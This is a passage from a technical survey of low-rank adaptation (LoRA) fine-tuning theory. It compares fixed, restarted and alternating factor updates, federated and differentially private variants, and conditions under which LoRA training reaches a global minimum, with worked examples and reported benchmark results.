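where λ_B and λ_A are the smallest eigenvalues of the average projections for a random B and a random A. With uniformly random subspaces these are r/d and r/k. For a square matrix, p therefore has no effect on the bound. For a layer with 4096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, drawing A gives a λ four times as large as drawing B, and because λ is linear in p, any mixture falls in between. The theory thus gives no reason to prefer a coin flip to the better fixed choice. Its main benefit is that one analysis covers many algorithms, including versions with variance reduction or compressed communication, and convex losses that are not smooth.

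### A problem that LoRA cannot solve

Malinovsky and colleagues motivate the restarts with the quadratic problem on which LoRA diverged at one learning rate and stopped far from the solution at smaller ones. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives the details. The weight is a 3 by 3 matrix and LoRA has rank 1. The loss adds up the squares of the nine entries, with a weight of 10 on the first and 1 on the others, plus a linear term. Its minimiser is a multiple of the matrix with rows

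(ε, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1),

where ε is at most 0.1. The first row is not a multiple of the others, so the matrix has rank 2. Starting from zero weights, a rank-1 update cannot reach it. For ε = 0.1, the best rank-1 matrix still leaves 14% of the initial excess loss, and no optimiser can improve on that.

This is compatible with the proofs that joint descent converges, because those proofs cover only the factor gradients, which can vanish while G stays large. An example is the loss ½‖W − I‖² for 2 by 2 matrices, with W0 = 0, A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 0)ᵀ. The only nonzero entry of BA is a 1 in the top left corner, and the only nonzero entry of G is a −1 in the bottom right. Both factor gradients are zero, so joint descent has converged, and its loss of ½ is the lowest that rank 1 allows. Full fine-tuning would reduce the loss to zero. The divergence that Malinovsky and colleagues saw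 is also consistent with these proofs, because it occurred at the fixed rate 1/L, for which the proofs give no guarantee.

RAC-LoRA escapes such a point because the next random A almost surely has a component in the neglected direction, which gives B a nonzero gradient. With a fixed A and no restarts, training converged at the rate 1/L but also missed the solution.

Chained LoRA also missed it in these runs, and the rank limit alone doesn't explain why. A new module starts with B at zero and a fresh random A, so the gradient for B is G·Aᵀ, which is almost surely nonzero whenever G is. With a small enough learning rate, the chain can't stop at a point where full fine-tuning would continue. The runs may have had too few restarts. Chained LoRA has no convergence proof, but this experiment doesn't prove that it must fail.

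Restarts can matter a lot when the rank is too low, as a test on handwritten digits shows. Malinovsky and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the digits 0 to 4 and adapted it to 5 to 9 at rank 1. Full fine-tuning reached 98.0% accuracy and LoRA 83.8%. LoRA with a fixed A reached only 62.3%, because each layer's update could use only one random combination of the layer's inputs. Restarts raised LoRA to 92.6% and the fixed-A version to 92.0%.

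Chaining modules helped little on four GLUE tasks, where one module was already enough. With RoBERTa-base at rank 2 and 100 epochs in total, LoRA had the highest average, 78.5, although it has no convergence guarantee for the full problem. Chained LoRA averaged 77.6, RAC-LoRA 77.0 and a fixed A 76.8.

### Averaging modules across clients

In federated learning, many parties, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which averages them. With LoRA, the server normally averages A and B separately. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* points out that the product of the averages is not the average of the products. For two clients, the difference is

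½(B₁ + B₂)·½(A₁ + A₂) − ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) = −¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

If two clients hold the two minima of the one-number model, (b, a) = (1, 1) and (0.1, 10), they have the same model, but averaging their factors gives 0.55 and 5.5, whose product is 3.025 instead of 1. In practice, clients start each round from the same factors, so the error is usually much smaller. It grows when they take many local steps or have very different data. The server could average the products instead, but the result for N clients can have rank up to Nr and may no longer fit into factors of rank r.

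The paper's solution, FFA-LoRA, gives every client the same fixed A₀. A₁ − A₂ is then zero, so averaging the clients' B matrices gives the exact average of their updates. Clients also send half as many numbers.

A fixed A also helps with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the result. The usual method clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. If both factors receive noise, ξ_B and ξ_A, the product becomes

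(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B·A + B·ξ_A + ξ_B·ξ_A.

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. In a simulation with a 1024 by 1024 matrix and rank 8, it exceeded the noise in full fine-tuning once the noise level passed 0.5. At 0.99, which the paper derives for a realistic privacy target, LoRA had about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning. If A is fixed, only the noise term ξ_B·A₀ remains.

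FFA-LoRA is also restricted to one random subspace. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) criticises it for this, and notes that other federated methods reduce the averaging error by alternating which factor they train.

### Newer tests on larger models

*Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven fine-tuning methods on ten pretrained models. The table gives some of its results at rank 16, averaged over three seeds. At equal rank, LoRA with a fixed A trains roughly half as many parameters as standard LoRA.

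| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | A fixed | RAC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MRPC | 87.57 | 88.46 | 87.56 | 87.69 |
| RoBERTa-large, CoLA | 64.58 | 62.42 | 63.42 | 59.84 |
| DeBERTa v3 base, TREC-50 | 90.15 | 89.29 | 90.67 | 89.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenBookQA | 88.80 | 87.53 | 88.47 | 87.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, CLUTRR | 50.29 | 48.70 | 51.69 | 49.65 |
| GPT-2 small, E2E (perplexity, lower is better) | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.36 | 3.34 |

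Keeping A fixed beat LoRA in four of these six comparisons, and redrawing A improved the result in only two. Cadenhead and colleagues conclude that no method is substantially better than the others across tasks. Most of these differences are small enough that the learning rate could explain them. In the same study, LoRA+ scored 28.80 on CoLA with RoBERTa-large, less than half of LoRA's score. Since LoRA+ is nearly equivalent to LoRA with a larger scale, this low score is more likely due to poor settings than to the method itself.

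They also tried a non-random A, whose first r columns form an identity matrix and whose other columns are zero. Training B then changes only the weights applied to the layer's first r inputs. They report that such sparse versions cut training time by up to 10% and peak memory by up to 15%. With RoBERTa-large on CoLA, this A scored 59.47, about four points below a random fixed A. With Llama 3 8B on CLUTRR, it scored 55.53, the highest of the ten methods compared.

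## The case for updating the factors in turn

Fixing A makes each step simple but confines the update to a random set of input directions. Updating the factors in turn keeps each step simple without this restriction. The optimiser first updates B with A fixed, as in the methods above, then updates A with B fixed, so that A can learn which input directions matter.

Alternating updates sometimes allow larger steps than joint updates, but still no single learning rate is safe for the whole run, because the smoothness constant of each half-step grows with the squared size of the fixed factor. In the one-number model, with loss ½(ba − t)², a joint step near a minimum multiplies the error ba − t by about 1 − η(a² + b²). A round of alternating updates multiplies it by about (1 − ηa²)(1 − ηb²). With t = 1, at the minimum (b, a) = (1, 1), joint steps are stable for learning rates below 1 and alternating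 steps for rates below 2. At (0.1, 10), both limits are about 0.02. The advantage disappears when one factor is much larger than the other, as at LoRA's usual start.

### Each half-step as a projection

*AltLoRA* combines alternation with the aim of LoRA-Pro, which is to follow the full gradient G as closely as the factors allow. With B fixed, it looks for the matrix X that minimises ‖sBX − G‖². This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and if B has full rank its only solution is

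X = (1/s)(BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀG = (1/s²)(BᵀB)⁻¹∇_A ℓ.

Moving A by −ηX changes the weight by −ηP_B·G, where P_B projects onto the column space of B. The method then computes the gradient G′ at the new weight and solves the corresponding problem for B. This second step changes the weight by −ηG′·P_A, where P_A projects onto the row space of the new A. Training needs only the usual factor gradients and the inverse of an r by r matrix.

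These are the preconditioned gradients of Zhang and Pilanci, applied one after the other. Alternation avoids counting the overlap between the two projections twice, because G′ already reflects the first half-step. It also removes the η² term, which contains the product of the changes to A and B. *AltLoRA* argues that this term matters in very wide networks, where preconditioning allows a constant learning rate, making the term as large as the others.

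In the one-number model, alternation tolerates larger steps than joint updating, but it isn't faster at every learning rate. Each alternating half-step multiplies the error by 1 − η, so a round multiplies it by (1 − η)². A joint preconditioned step multiplies a small error by about 1 − 2η. At η = 1, the first half-step lands exactly on a minimum, while the joint step only flips the sign of the error. At η = 0.5, the joint step removes almost all of the error, while the alternating round leaves a quarter of it.

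Solving for one factor at a time also avoids a choice that LoRA-Pro has to make. Many pairs of factor steps give the same first-order change in the weight, and LoRA-Pro selects one of them through an extra r by r matrix. *AltLoRA* reports that LoRA-Pro's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 31.74 to 57.57 depending on this choice.

Momentum also needs a correction, because the running average M of B's gradient is defined relative to the old A. After A changes to A′, the product MA′ no longer has the same direction as MA. AltLoRA replaces M with the M̃ that minimises ‖MA − M̃A′‖², which is M·A·A′ᵀ(A′A′ᵀ)⁻¹. With this correction, equivalent factor pairs produce the same change in the weight. A variant, AltLoRA+, also divides by the recent size of the gradients, as Adam does, and loses this property.

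### Convergence and the starting point

*AltLoRA* proves convergence, without momentum, on the two-layer ReLU problem that Zhang and Pilanci studied. The rate doesn't depend on the condition number of the data, and the proof doesn't need their special start from a singular value decomposition. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* states an explicit rate for the same kind of problem. If P is the number of activation patterns and δ the restricted isometry constant, each round multiplies the loss by at most (1 − η_c)², where

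η_c = 2P(1 − δ)(η − ½η²(1 + δ + 1/P)).

For P = 1, δ = 0 and η = 0.5, the factor is ¼.

Such a rate can't hold from every starting point. A counterexample uses 2 by 2 matrices with W0 = 0, a target whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the bottom right corner, and the loss ½‖W − target‖². If A starts at (1, 0) and B at (1, 0)ᵀ, every half-step shrinks the top left entry of W and leaves the bottom right entry at 0. The loss falls from 1 towards ½ but never below it, although a rank-1 solution with zero loss exists. A random start almost surely avoids this exact case.

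The method can work very well from LoRA's usual initialisation if it updates B first. Suppose that the rank is 1 and the task requires the update uvᵀ. As in ordinary LoRA, the first half-step aligns B with the output direction u. The projection P_B then loses nothing, so the half-step for A removes a fraction η of all the remaining error. If the method updates A first, the gradient for A is zero, so the first half-step changes nothing.

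### How much of AltLoRA's gain comes from alternating

On Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8, AltLoRA scored 74.49 on GSM8K and AltLoRA+ scored 76.91, compared with 66.11 for LoRA, 73.12 for LoRA-Pro and 73.31 for full fine-tuning. On HumanEval, a programming test, AltLoRA scored 45.91 and AltLoRA+ scored 50.10, compared with 40.31 for LoRA and 50.81 for full fine-tuning. Raising AltLoRA's rank to 128 did not improve its GSM8K score. On five GLUE tasks with the language model T5-base, the three methods scored nearly the same. LoRA averaged 87.88, AltLoRA 87.55 and AltLoRA+ 88.30.

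The LoRA baseline on GSM8K may be weak. Tuned LoRA scored 75.51 on the same base model in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, though the two training set-ups may differ in other ways.

A further test on GSM8K separates the update schedule from the rest of the method.

| Schedule | LoRA | AltLoRA | AltLoRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, A first | 66.11 | 74.49 | 76.91 |
| Alternating, B first | 67.66 | 76.31 | 76.97 |
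| Joint | 66.43 | 74.21 | 76.56 |

Rescaling the gradients and correcting the momentum adds about 8 points under every schedule. Alternating instead of updating jointly changes the score by between −0.32 and 2.10 points, while LoRA's score had a standard deviation of 1.43 across seeds. Most of AltLoRA's advantage therefore does not come from alternation. Updating B first scores higher than updating A first in all three columns, as the zero gradient at the start would suggest, but the difference for AltLoRA+ is only 0.06 points.

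### Private training across clients

The largest reported gains from alternation come from federated training with differential privacy, where clients add noise to their gradients. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* attributes three problems in this setting to updating both factors at once: each factor follows a direction that the other's step has made outdated, the noise in A multiplies the noise in B, and the averaged model ends up in a sharper region of the loss.

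LA-LoRA updates B on odd local steps and A on even ones, and each client sends both factors to the server at the end of a round. An older method, RoLoRA, switches factors only between communication rounds. LA-LoRA also smooths the noisy gradient before each step by averaging neighbouring entries with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, divided by 16.

The explanation in terms of noise is only partly convincing. Within one step, noise enters only one factor, so no product of two noise terms arises. But after two steps both factors contain noise, and multiplying them produces that term again. For a given number of steps, alternation does halve how often each factor receives noise.

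The evidence for the first problem is also hard to interpret. The paper measures the cosine similarity between the gradients for A and B, which late in private federated training was 0.337 with joint updates and 0.445 with alternating ones. But one gradient's entries correspond to input features and the other's to output features, so it is unclear why the two should agree. The evidence on sharpness is more direct: for the image model Swin-B on the 100-class image set CIFAR-100, alternation alone lowered the largest curvature from 101.62 to 64.77.

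The accuracy gains are large. The table shows results at a privacy budget of ε = 3, where a lower ε means stricter privacy.

| Updates | Filter | Swin-B, CIFAR-100 | Swin-B, Tiny-ImageNet | RoBERTa-base, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | No | 56.52 | 30.64 | 86.31 |
| Joint | Yes | 69.08 | 49.85 | 87.06 |
| Alternating | No | 70.38 | 53.07 | 88.92 |
| Alternating | Yes | 75.29 | 61.97 | 89.83 |

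On the two image tasks, joint training with the filter scores within about three points of alternation without it. This suggests that much of the problem is noise, which either the filter or alternation can reduce. The filter also accounts for part of LA-LoRA's lead over RoLoRA. On Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 1, LA-LoRA scored 60.68 with the filter and 52.72 without it, while RoLoRA scored 43.85. Switching between the factors after one, two or five steps made little difference, changing accuracy by less than 0.7 points.

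Alternation helps much less outside private federated training. With the smaller model Swin-T on CIFAR-100 and no filter, it added 11.22 points in private federated training, 1.18 in private training on one machine and 0.69 in federated training without privacy. These results are good evidence for alternation when noise and differences between clients combine, but weak evidence for using it in ordinary fine-tuning.

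LA-LoRA also reintroduces the averaging error, because its clients return different versions of both factors. RoLoRA avoids this error, as fixing A does, by having clients share one factor throughout a round.

### Training without a server

*ADF-LoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that have no server and average their factors only with the clients they happen to connect to. Joint updates create the same averaging error here, but RoLoRA's remedy no longer works because it depends on every client holding the same frozen factor. If clients exchange only the factor they are currently training, their copies of the frozen one drift apart and the error returns.

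ADF-LoRA still trains one factor at a time, and all clients switch factors after a fixed number of rounds, but it averages both factors whenever clients communicate. This keeps the clients' frozen factors close together, though it doesn't make the averages exact.

The experiments used RoBERTa-large with ten clients, 150 rounds and a 10% chance per round that any two clients communicate. Over four GLUE tasks, ADF-LoRA averaged 85.05% accuracy, joint LoRA 84.58%, RoLoRA 82.84% and LoRA with a fixed A 82.68%. Plain alternation, as in RoLoRA, was clearly worse than the joint updates it was meant to stabilise. ADF-LoRA beat joint LoRA on MNLI (76.24 against 73.04) and QQP (81.29 against 80.77) but lost on SST-2 and QNLI.

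Its small overall lead depends on the interval between switches. Switching every 5 rounds gave the average of 85.05. Intervals of 1, 10 and 20 rounds gave averages of 84.35, 83.93 and 84.21, all below joint LoRA's.

The convergence theorem offers limited support for updating the factors in turn. It assumes that the loss is smooth in each factor, with a constant that does not depend on the other factor, which fails for LoRA unless the factors stay bounded. It also bounds the disagreement between clients by its starting value times a multiplier that shrinks every round. Clients that start with identical factors would then never differ, although local training on different data makes them diverge.

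### Which schedule lowers the loss more in one step

Final accuracy depends on rescaling, filters and noise as well as the schedule. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature*, isolate the schedule's effect by using plain gradient descent and comparing the loss each schedule gives after one step from the same point.

Write g_A and g_B for the factor gradients, arranged as vectors, and H_BA for the mixed second derivatives of the loss, with H_AB as its transpose. Let B go first. Both schedules move B by −ηg_B. The joint update then moves A by −ηg_A, but the alternating update computes a new gradient for A, which is

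g_A − ηH_AB·g_B

up to terms of order η². The alternating update therefore leaves A at a point that differs from the joint one by η²H_AB·g_B. To leading order the slope of the loss there is still g_A, so

loss after alternating − loss after joint = η²·g_Bᵀ·H_BA·g_A + O(η³).

If this number is negative, the step gives a lower loss when the factors are updated in turn than when they are updated together. The formula is symmetric in A and B, so which factor is updated first affects the result only at order η³.

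When the sign is negative, a descent step in B makes A's gradient larger, so the alternating update takes a longer step in A. When it is positive, the step in B has already achieved part of the loss reduction that updating A would have given, so A's gradient shrinks and the alternating step is shorter. For small learning rates, the longer step lowers the loss more.

In the one-number model, the gradients are a(ba − t) for b and b(ba − t) for a, and the mixed derivative is 2ba − t. The leading term is

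η²·ba(2ba − t)(ba − t)²,

which has the sign of ba(2ba − t). For positive t, alternation wins while the product lies between 0 and t/2, and joint updates win once it exceeds t/2. The table shows one step with η = 0.1, a = 1 and t = 1, with b going first.

| Starting b | Loss after joint | Loss after alternating | Predicted difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25598 | 0.25515 | −0.00077 | −0.00083 |
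| 0.8 | 0.01392 | 0.01409 | 0.00019 | 0.00017 |

At LoRA's usual start, where b = 0, the leading term is zero. Updating a first leaves it unchanged, so the two schedules take the same step. Updating b first gives alternation a small gain of order η³, with a loss of 0.4042 instead of 0.4050. The model thus predicts a small advantage for alternation early in training and for joint updates near a minimum. LoRA-E², an earlier method by Zhu and some of the same colleagues, follows this pattern. It first alternates updates, starting with B, and then updates both factors jointly.

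### Following the difference over many steps

After the first step, the two runs are at different points and the one-step formula no longer applies directly. Zhu and colleagues track the difference Δ between their parameters. With H for the full matrix of second derivatives at the joint run's current point, each step changes it to

(I − ηH)Δ + η²·(new correction) + O(η³).

The first term carries the old difference forward, and the new correction is H_AB·g_B in the entries for A and zero in those for B. The difference in loss is then approximately gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, where g is the gradient of the joint run. One schedule can therefore have the lower loss because of steps it took much earlier, even if the other would reduce the loss more on the next step from a common point.

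Zhu and colleagues tested this on T5-base with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices. They trained for 500 steps on eight fixed examples from SST-2, a sentiment classification task, and used all eight to compute every gradient. The alternating run updated B first. It had the lower loss at steps 1–132 and 208–500, while the joint run had the lower loss at steps 133–207. The one-number model explains the switch at step 133 but not the one at step 208.

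The formula identified the leading run at 97.6% of the steps. It placed the first switch one step late and the second ten steps late, and its only other error was at step 79. A version that used the previous step's measured difference between the runs was right at 99.6% of the steps.

These rates need a baseline, because alternation led at most steps in all three experiments that Zhu and colleagues ran.

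| Experiment | Always naming alternation | Difference computed from the start | Difference measured at the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network, MNIST digits | 91.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Federated ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 83.4% | 93.2% |
| LoRA on T5-base, SST-2 | 85.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% |

For LoRA and the eight-layer network, the formula does much better than always picking alternation, but in the federated experiment it does worse. It can help diagnose a result but can't forecast one, because both versions use gradients and second derivatives from the two completed runs, and by then it is already known which run has the lower loss.

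The LoRA test left out most of what makes fine-tuning difficult, including mini-batch noise, dropout, momentum and Adam, and it measured only training loss on eight examples. Zhu and colleagues leave noisy gradients and adaptive optimisers to future work. In a separate run with mini-batches from 2,000 SST-2 examples, alternating updates led early and joint updates led later, so the two T5 experiments favoured different schedules towards the end.

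### The same path for small steps

The difference between the schedules shrinks with the learning rate η. Zhu and colleagues bound the distance between the two runs by a constant times η over a fixed training time (η times the number of steps). The bound assumes that the gradient and its first two derivatives stay bounded.

*Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* proves the limiting case. As the step size goes to zero, joint and alternating gradient descent follow the same continuous path, on which both factors move downhill at once:

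dA/dt = −∇_A ℓ and dB/dt = −∇_B ℓ.

The result also covers mixtures of the two schedules, and schedules that update one factor several times before updating the other. It assumes that the factors stay bounded during training, and that the gradient is bounded and smooth on bounded regions.

For plain gradient descent with small steps, alternating the updates therefore does not steer training towards better solutions. Any advantage has to come from finite steps, noise or a change to the gradients, such as AltLoRA's rescaling. However, the small-step limit applies to a fixed training time. The constant in Zhu and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with that time, so two runs that start close together can still separate later, for example near a saddle.

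### The cost of a fresh gradient

Zhu and colleagues compare one joint step with one full alternating round, which takes about twice as much compute because it needs a second pass through the network. In the one-number example with b = 0.2, an alternating round reaches a loss of 0.2552, less than 0.001 better than one joint step. Two joint steps, which need the same number of gradient computations as the alternating round, reach 0.2014, so the gain from alternating is far too small to justify the second pass in this example.

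AltLoRA avoids the extra pass by counting each half-step as one training step. Each batch then trains only one factor, so each factor receives half as many updates. On Llama-3.1-8B, AltLoRA took 2 hours 34 minutes and used 22.56 GB of memory, LoRA took 2 hours 13 minutes and used 22.26 GB, and LoRA-Pro took 4 hours 5 minutes and used 40.12 GB.

In private training, alternation can save both time and memory. On CIFAR-100 with Swin-B, LA-LoRA without its filter took 17.30 seconds per round, compared with 30.35 for joint LoRA, and halved the reported memory from 3,524 to 1,762 MB. This is probably because private training has to clip a separate gradient for every example, and LA-LoRA does this for only one factor per step.

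The factors can also be updated in turn without computing a new gradient each time. In *Faster Than SVD, Smarter Than SGD*, Almansoori, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) look for the rank-r product closest to BA − ηG, the weight change that a full gradient step would produce. Their method, OPLoRA, solves for B with A fixed, then for A with the new B fixed, and can repeat this with the same G. It stores each layer's inputs and output gradients, so it can compute products such as G·Aᵀ for any new A without forming G.

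A single joint step of this procedure reproduces Zhang and Pilanci's preconditioned update, while one or two alternating rounds come close to the best rank-r approximation. From LoRA's usual start, even one round turns A towards the main input directions of G, whereas an ordinary first step leaves A unchanged. However, the method does not recompute the network's gradient after B changes, as a true alternating update would. Almansoori and colleagues acknowledge that it performs worse than LoRA trained with Adam, even when it uses the same amount of memory as Adam.

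## Whether training ends at a global minimum

The convergence proofs for joint descent guarantee only that the gradient with respect to the factors becomes small, which is also true at saddle points and poor local minima. Two results show that LoRA training ends at a global minimum of the training loss under certain conditions, but neither fully covers an ordinary fine-tuning run. The first requires a higher rank than most people use. The second does not rule out a particular kind of bad solution, although in the paper's experiments this appeared only when training started from unusually large random factors.

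### Why descent tends to avoid saddles

At a second-order stationary point, the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Every local minimum is such a point, but the saddle at the origin of the one-number model is not.

Gradient descent rarely stops at a saddle like this, because it amplifies any displacement in the downward direction. Near the origin, a + b grows at every step while a − b shrinks, so training can converge to the origin from nearby only if a + b is exactly zero. LoRA's initialisation does not meet this condition, and mini-batch noise would soon break it even if it did.

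For the general case, *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) relies on two older theorems. Lee, Simchowitz, Jordan and Recht showed in 2016 that gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not converge to a saddle point with a downward direction. Ge, Huang, Jin and Yuan proved a similar result for noisy stochastic gradient descent in 2015. LoRA fits these theorems only roughly. The 2016 proof needs a smoothness constant, which LoRA has only while its factors stay bounded. It also assumes that all parameters start at random values, but in LoRA only A does. If one accepts this approximation, it remains to show that every second-order stationary point is a global minimum.

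### Enough rank in the kernel regime

In the kernel regime, the network's output is linear in the change to its weights. The usual losses are convex in the output, so they are also convex in the full weight matrix. Spurious local minima can therefore arise only from writing the weight update as the product BA.

Jang and colleagues consider N training examples and a network with K outputs. They stack B and Aᵀ into a matrix V, as Mu and Klabjan do, and add the term ⟨P, VVᵀ⟩ to the loss, where P is a small random matrix that makes this term a quadratic penalty on the factors. If

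r(r + 1)/2 > K·N,

then for almost every P the perturbed loss has no spurious local minima, and every second-order stationary point is a global minimum.

The first case in the proof is a module with an unused direction, a unit vector w with Bw = 0 and wᵀA = 0. Adding uwᵀ to B and wvᵀ to A then changes the product by exactly uvᵀ. Without penalties, this changes the loss by ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ to leading order, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. At a second-order stationary point, no choice of u and v can lower the loss this way, so G must be zero. Because the loss is convex in the product, it is then at its global minimum.

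A counting argument then shows that an unused direction must exist. If V had full rank r, a symmetric matrix built from G and P would have to map r independent directions to zero, which imposes r(r + 1)/2 conditions. But G depends on the factors only through K·N numbers, the derivatives of the loss with respect to each output on each example. When r(r + 1)/2 exceeds K·N, almost no P can satisfy all the conditions.

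For 1,000 examples and one output, the theorem requires rank 45, since 45 × 46/2 = 1,035 and rank 44 gives only 990. The common ranks 8 and 16 are enough for only 35 and 135 examples. For 100,000 examples, the required rank is 447. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 the theorem would require rank 447 for a single predicted token. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so LoRA may well reach a global minimum at much lower ranks.

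The theorem also does not cover P = 0, the case that people train in practice. Jang and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that spurious minima are absent in typical problems. With a perturbation of size ε, the solution's regularised loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2ε times the sum of the best update's singular values.

Jang and colleagues tested their theorem on linearised models, including RoBERTa-base on six language tasks. Each task had 32 examples and two outputs, for which the theorem requires rank 11. LoRA reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning, but more slowly at lower ranks. They suspect that a low rank creates plateaus or saddles that slow training but do not permanently stop it.

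The linear approximation is a further restriction. Dayi and Chen (2024) point out in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* that it mainly suits fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, and that even then it fails for some language tasks.

### Weight decay as a nuclear-norm penalty

Weight decay shrinks the trained parameters at each step. Under plain SGD, this is equivalent to adding (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss, where λ sets the strength. This penalty depends on how the product is split into factors. In the one-number model, the penalty is λ at the minimum (1, 1) and about 50λ at the equivalent minimum (0.1, 10).

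For a given product w = ba, the smallest value of ½(a² + b²) is |w|, which training reaches when the factors have equal size. The corresponding result for matrices is

min over BA = X of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = ‖X‖_*,

where the nuclear norm ‖X‖_* is the sum of X's singular values. Minimising the loss with weight decay on the factors is therefore equivalent to minimising it over all updates of rank at most r with the penalty λ‖X‖_*. At every stationary point with λ > 0, the factors also satisfy AAᵀ = BᵀB, so weight decay removes most of the rescaling symmetry.

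A nuclear-norm penalty favours low rank because its slope is the same for small singular values as for large ones. For the loss ½(w − t)² with positive t and penalty λ|w|, the solution is t − λ if t is larger than λ and zero otherwise. For ½‖X − T‖² with target matrix T and penalty λ‖X‖_*, the same rule applies to each singular value of T, so those below λ become zero in the solution.

Kim, Kim and Ryu measured this effect by fully fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, both with a nuclear-norm penalty. They recorded the highest rank among the updates to the adapted matrices.

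| λ | SST-2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 749 | 752 |
| 0.0005 | – | 23 |
| 0.001 | 107 | 12 |
| 0.003 | – | 4 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | – |
| 0.1 | 1 | – |

Without weight decay, the updates had almost full rank, so the existence of a low-rank global minimiser cannot be assumed. With λ = 0.001, a rank-16 module could represent the CIFAR-100 solution but not the SST-2 one. Training found these solutions, but nobody has proved that they are global minima. AdamW, the optimiser that most people use, applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradients, so the equivalence with the nuclear norm is not exact in its case.

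### A global minimum or a visible failure

Kim, Kim and Ryu drop the kernel assumption and instead assume that the loss is well behaved near the best solution. Let X be the update BA, with s = 1, and let f(X) be the full fine-tuning loss before the penalty. They assume that f(X) + λ‖X‖_* has a global minimiser X* of rank r*, and that the module's rank r is at least r*. Two constants then describe f within a distance D of X*, for updates of rank at most r:

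- Restricted strong convexity, with constant α > 0, requires ⟨∇f(X) − ∇f(X*), X − X*⟩ ≥ α‖X − X*‖². The gradient must therefore grow at least in proportion to the distance from X*.
- Restricted smoothness, with constant β, limits the curvature of f to β along changes of the form UX + XV, where U and V are rank-one matrices of unit norm.

Both are weaker than ordinary strong convexity and smoothness because they apply only to low-rank updates near one point.

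Suppose that LoRA training reaches a second-order stationary point within distance D of X*. If 2α > β, this point is a global minimum. The matrix loss ½‖X − T‖² is an example, since α and β both equal 1. If 2α ≤ β, which Kim, Kim and Ryu expect in most practical cases, the point is either a global minimum or a spurious solution with full rank r. Writing σᵢ for the singular values of X in decreasing order, a spurious solution must satisfy

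σ_r ≥ (2α/β)·σ_{r*}

and

‖X − X*‖² ≥ (σ²_{r*+1} + … + σ²_r) / (1 − 2ασ_{r*}/(βσ_r)).

The proof uses the fact that a module's weakest direction, whose strength is σ_r, can be replaced with a more useful one. At a second-order stationary point, no such replacement lowers the loss, so the gradient outside the directions of X is at most λ + βσ_r. A global minimum requires it to be at most λ. If σ_r is small, the point almost meets this condition, and strong convexity then forces X to equal X*. The argument does not rule out other solutions when σ_r is fairly large.

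For RoBERTa-base on SST-2 with rank 8 and λ = 0.01, Kim, Kim and Ryu estimate β/α at about 8, and the minimiser in the table above has rank 3. The eighth singular value of a spurious solution would then have to be at least a quarter as large as its third. Anyone could check this after training, which is why they say that LoRA "fails loudly". The check is informative only when r is greater than r*. When they are equal, σ_r and σ_{r*} are the same number, so the first condition always holds if 2α ≤ β.

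Kim, Kim and Ryu also describe spurious solutions as large, but the second inequality supports this less well. It compares a spurious solution X's distance from X* with X's own singular values. In the rank-8 example, if all eight singular values of X are 0.1, the inequality only requires X to be at least about 0.26 from X*. If X* has norm 1, every such X is far enough away, even though its norm is just 0.28. The bound becomes very large only when σ_r is close to the threshold in the first condition.

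### How well the assumptions hold

The constants α and β are hard to measure. Kim, Kim and Ryu estimated them from 1,000 random samples with D = 5 and λ = 0.01, and reported the weight matrix with the worst ratio.

| Rank | α | β | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.0492 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 0.0539 | 18.7 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.0726 | 320.8 |
| 64 | −0.0445 | 0.3371 | – |

No rank reaches the favourable case, which needs a ratio below 2. At rank 64, α is negative, so the theorem does not apply. The true values are probably worse at every rank, because α is a minimum and β a maximum over the whole neighbourhood, and random samples rarely include the most extreme directions.

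The first theory therefore favours a high rank and the second a low one. Jang and colleagues need a high rank because their loss is already convex in the full weight, so extra rank only removes obstacles created by writing the update as a product of two matrices. For Kim, Kim and Ryu, a higher rank enlarges the set of updates on which f must behave well. Their estimate of α turns negative between ranks 32 and 64, a range that includes the rank of 45 that the kernel result requires for 1,000 examples.

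A similar theorem holds, with small errors, when the best update X* has only approximately low rank. It guarantees a solution within ε of the global minimum only if the distance from X* to a low-rank matrix is small compared with ε³.

The theorem also covers only the neighbourhood of X*, but training starts at X = 0. Weight decay limits the distance between them, because ‖X*‖_* cannot exceed the starting loss divided by λ. For a two-class task that starts at chance level, with a loss of 0.69 and λ = 0.01, this bound is 69. X* may be much smaller, but the bound alone does not guarantee that training starts within a distance of 5 from X*.

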